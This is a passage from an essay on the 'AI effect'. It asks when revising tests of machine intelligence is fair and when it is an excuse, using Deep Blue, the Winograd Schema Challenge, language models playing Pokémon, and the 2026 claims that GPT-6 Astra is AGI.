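The misquotation describes a fairly harmless change in how people classify software. Once a program for reading scanned text works well, people think of it as ordinary software, and AI researchers move on to unsolved problems, without anyone having to revise their idea of intelligence. Tesler's own version is about people who do revise it. He explains that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they think only humans have, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

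Krašovec has a different explanation. We experience our own intelligence as self-awareness, so calling a machine intelligent seems to imply that it is self-aware. People are confident that it isn't, so they deny that it is intelligent. This may explain some denials, but it is a philosophical argument rather than an experimental finding.

Some denials come before a machine succeeds, though Krašovec also says they always come after. Ned Block described his machine with a table of replies in 1981, long before any program could hold a convincing conversation. Krašovec thinks early AI wasn't intelligent because it only applied preset rules. By that standard, the chess computer Deep Blue probably wasn't intelligent either, so even a critic of the AI effect might agree that chess was a poor test.

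### Telling a fair revision from an excuse

Suppose a driving examiner always uses the same route, and a learner passes by memorising every turn. Changing the route is fair, because the learner passed without being able to drive anywhere else. But demanding that the learner also explain how a gearbox works is an excuse, because the examiner thought of this requirement only after the pass and most good drivers would fail it.

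The same standards apply to tests of machines. Revising a test is fair when a pass shows that a machine can succeed without the ability the test was meant to measure. A revision is suspect when critics give their reason only after the pass and that reason would also exclude people. Giving the reason late doesn't by itself make a revision unfair, because a shortcut may be impossible to foresee.

A fair revision also leads to a prediction. If the learner memorised the route, they should get lost on a new one. If the machine used a shortcut, it should do badly at a similar task where the shortcut doesn't work. If it does well there too, the critic should withdraw the objection.

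Probability also limits what a critic can say. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system has general intelligence and a 50% chance that it will pass a test. If a failure would lower your 20% to 5%, a pass must raise it to 35%, because the two possible estimates have to average 20%. A pass can leave your opinion almost unchanged only if you expected it. If you had put the chance of a pass at 90%, a pass would raise your estimate from 20% to only about 22%. Critics who plan to dismiss a pass should therefore say beforehand that they expect one.

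### Chess

In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the book that popularised Tesler's remark, Hofstadter similarly speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

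Experts were still underestimating chess programs in 1996, when the world champion, Garry Kasparov, narrowly beat Deep Blue. McDermott (1997) recalls in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* telling his AI students after the match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.

Deep Blue won mainly by calculation. According to the Washington Examiner, it could evaluate 200 million outcomes a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes available for an average move. It looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position, with a large penalty for losing a queen and a smaller one for bishops stuck behind their own pawns. Then it chose the move with the best prospects.

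Hofstadter had changed his mind by February 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game of the first match. He told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without deep thought to flying without flapping your wings.

McDermott used almost the same comparison to defend Deep Blue. He wrote that denying it really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Both men accepted that the computer got a human result by other means. They disagreed about whether to call those means thinking, which a chess match can't settle.

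The match did disprove Hofstadter's prediction that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, since Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts. So it was fair to drop chess as a test of general intelligence. The reason for dropping it came only after Deep Blue had won, but it doesn't exclude people, because a chess champion can also learn draughts and discuss poetry.

The Washington Examiner commentary gave a worse reason, which was that Deep Blue wasn't AI at all, because AI means getting a machine to emulate human thinking. By that rule, a machine could do everything a person can and still not count as AI if it worked differently inside.

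In 1998, Selmer Bringsjord, who taught logic and AI, published "Chess Is Too Easy". According to *Blues for Deep Blue*, a summary in The Wilson Quarterly, he accepted that computers might one day regularly beat grandmasters but argued that they would never be the intellectual equals of people. He preferred a contest in which a person and a machine each write a very short story from the same opening sentence. Many adults would struggle to write a good one, and a language model can now produce a passable one in seconds. No test, even one they proposed themselves, will persuade somebody who thinks that no machine could ever match people.

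Deep Blue's win drew other responses besides McCorduck's chorus of critics. Some scientists hailed it as a landmark on the way to human-level intelligence. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls "astonishment and grief" among those who saw the result as a symbol of humanity's submission to computers. Others shrugged, surprised that people could still compete at all.

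### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test that didn't involve fooling anybody. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. For example, if a trophy didn't fit in a suitcase because "it was too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The grammar is identical, so a machine apparently has to know something about putting objects into containers to work out what "it" means. Levesque wanted sentences that adults would understand without noticing any difficulty, and he rejected those that gave away the answer, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant.

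In 2012, Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote that access to a large body of English text might not help a machine much. That assumption turned out to be the weak point of the test's design.

People averaged about 92% on the schemas when David Bender tested them in 2015. The following year, a contest offered $25,000 to any program that reached 90%, just below the human average. The best program scored 58% in the first round, where guessing would have earned about 45%.

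Scores rose quickly once researchers tried large language models. In 2019, GPT-2 scored about 71% without training on schemas. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released about 44,000 similar problems that they had paid people online to write. A filtering program picked out about 12,000 that were hard to guess from word associations, and the researchers kept the rest as extra training material. A language model trained on this collection scored 90% on Levesque's original schemas.

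Some of the originals were also easier than they looked. Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that simple word associations could solve about 13% of them. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof without understanding what happened, because people write about repairing roofs far more often than trees.

Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and two colleagues reviewed these results in a 2022 paper, "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". They accepted that machines had beaten the challenge, but concluded that the problem of common sense remained unsolved.

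This revision was fair at the time. The systems had practised on tens of thousands of similar problems, and people don't need such practice to work out why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase. If the objection was right, the same systems would also make silly mistakes elsewhere, as language models of the time often did. The objection is much weaker against the models of late 2026, which can operate a computer for hours and solve mathematical problems that nobody has written about. A critic who still thinks these models lack common sense needs a new test that they fail and most people pass.

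### Two predictions about Pokémon

In March 2025, while Claude was going round in circles in Mt. Moon, one reader of Bradshaw's post called the livestream "convincing evidence" that language models were far from AGI. The reader predicted a laboratory would eventually solve the game and many people would publicly change their minds. The reader planned to reply that the training data had included the whole discussion of how a language model should beat Pokémon, that the scaffolding (the harness) had kept the model "on rails", and that somebody had carefully chosen its possible actions.

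Another reader expected an AI to finish Pokémon Red within three months. Everyone who had become more sceptical after watching Claude would then have to reconsider.

The prediction about timing was nearly right. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game, less than two months later. Claude took 14 months. Metaculus had a question on when Claude would win, and one user recalled that the 2025 forecasts were much too optimistic. By February 2026, users mostly expected a win in May or June, and Claude won in May.

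The reader who planned to dismiss the win was right about Gemini, because its harness had special helpers for mazes and boulders. But those reasons apply less well to later wins. The table compares Gemini's first win with Claude Fable 5's vision-only run of FireRed in June 2026, and includes Bradshaw's complaint about wasted steps.

| Reason for discounting a win | Gemini, May 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 | Would it discount a person's win? |
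|---|---|---|---|
| The model had read about the game | Applies | Applies | Only if the person had read a guide |
| The harness did part of the work | Applies | Hardly applies | Only if somebody had helped |
| Somebody had chosen the possible actions | Partly applies | Hardly applies | Yes, if the actions are just the buttons |
| The model wasted tens of thousands of steps | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | Rarely |

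The objection about chosen actions is reasonable when a model can use the harness to walk across a map. But if the model can only press buttons, the objection also applies to a child playing on a Game Boy, which has eight buttons, counting the four directions.

The objection about reading has held up best. The reader was thinking of the debate about language models playing Pokémon, while most of the evidence is about walkthroughs written for people, but the same principle applies. The objection was fair because the reader made it before the win and because it predicted that models would do worse in an unfamiliar game, as Fable 5 later did in qingze's experiment.

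The reader had less justification for treating Claude's failure as convincing evidence while planning to ignore a success. Those positions are consistent only if Claude was almost certain to succeed for reasons unrelated to general intelligence. The word "eventually" suggests the reader thought so, but the reader gave no date or probability, so nobody can check.

Bradshaw announced a new standard of his own in April 2025, shortly before Gemini finished the game. He said he wouldn't be impressed until models stopped wasting tens of thousands of confused steps on moderate progress. In a footnote, he joked about how heavy the goalposts were. But no language model had finished the game when he changed his standard, and people don't normally waste so many steps. GPT-5 met the new standard when it won that August, although it had more help from its harness than Claude did.

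The friend of Bradshaw's who wrote most of a post about Claude's win in May 2026 didn't think Opus 4.7 was much more intelligent than earlier versions, but thought several small improvements had finally added up to a win. The post also argued that Pokémon Red had never been an ideal test, because success depended so much on reading pixelated graphics and because models knew the game from their training. In its first run, for example, Gemini got past Cerulean City because it remembered that the way out was behind a small tree on the east side. But the models knew little or nothing about how to solve individual puzzles, so the post still attributed their success mostly to general ability.

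The point about graphics differs from the point about memory. If trouble reading the graphics held the models back, their earlier failures were weaker evidence about their reasoning than people thought, but that is no reason to discount the win.

One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after all the publicity. Another replied that the company would surely have done so earlier, and that the improvement looked too gradual to have come from such training. The vision-only run a month later resolved most of the remaining complaints about harnesses, although Anthropic published little of it.

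Two other readers in March 2025 had named harder tests in advance. One said that people who changed their minds over a single game would deserve criticism, but that success at a wide variety of games would be a good reason to do so. Systems such as Lumine 2 have since made some progress towards that. The other thought a language model with good planning might beat Pokémon but would almost certainly be unable to do robotics. Language models have since had some success at controlling a simulated humanoid, so the prediction about robotics already looks doubtful.

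### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, imagined people asking in a couple of years when AGI had been created. "I think it might be about this model," he said. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. A few days later, Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

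Brockman's claim is hard to test because it is partly a prediction about what people will say later. He did cite evidence, including Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games and its skill at operating a computer.

ARC Prize, which runs those games, said when it launched them that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and repeated this after Astra got such a score.

For its next tests, the foundation is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to make better AI systems. Both are worth measuring, but most people would fail such tests, so passing them would not be a fair requirement for AGI.

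In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He proposed testing it on the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, and said that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. He was judging success strictly, since current models can discuss whole novels and films in detail. But he had published the list nearly two years earlier, so he can't have tailored it to Astra.

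Marcus also took some credit for the result, calling it "extraordinarily vindicating". He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and Astra kept shorthand notes on the objects and rules in each game. His response suggests that he does not belittle every success.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh said he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This standard is better than most because it refers to something nearly everybody can do. But Walsh didn't name a task, so somebody would have to find one through the kind of search Shane Legg proposes. Walsh also doubted that Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities", though no individual person has matched them all either.

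Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in evaluating AI at the University of Sydney, questioned what "smarter than humans" means: which humans, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory. She didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her questions are good, but the lack of a stable definition is a reason to say that nobody can tell whether Astra has achieved AGI, not that it hasn't, and it counts equally against Brockman's claim.

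In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that Astra's record scores came from heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. This poorly explains Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, because even the adapted set-up gave it no advice about the games. A better objection is that short games with fixed rules cover only a small part of what people do.

### Definitions that became easier to meet

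People who want to announce AGI can also change the pass mark. OpenAI's charter compares AI systems with people at paid work, but when reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman was in effect treating AGI as a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term".

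Loosening a definition can be fair when the old one excluded people. For example, dropping the Metaculus requirement to score at least 75% in each of 57 exam subjects would be reasonable, because hardly anyone could meet it. Loosening is suspect when it happens just in time to allow a particular system to pass, or when the new standard would include systems that nobody thinks are generally intelligent.

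Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah loosened the Turing test by treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark. In Jones and Bergen's games against Prolific users, even ELIZA came close to reaching that mark. Forrester's criteria for "competent" AGI were also too loose, but Forrester can't have written them to fit Astra.

Brockman's version is harder to defend. He praised Astra for filling in forms and navigating web pages "often at superhuman speed", but ordinary software has been faster than people at many office tasks for decades. A "spiritual concept" also has no pass mark, so no system could fail to meet it. To show that Astra meets the charter's definition, OpenAI would need to compare it with people across a broad sample of paid work.
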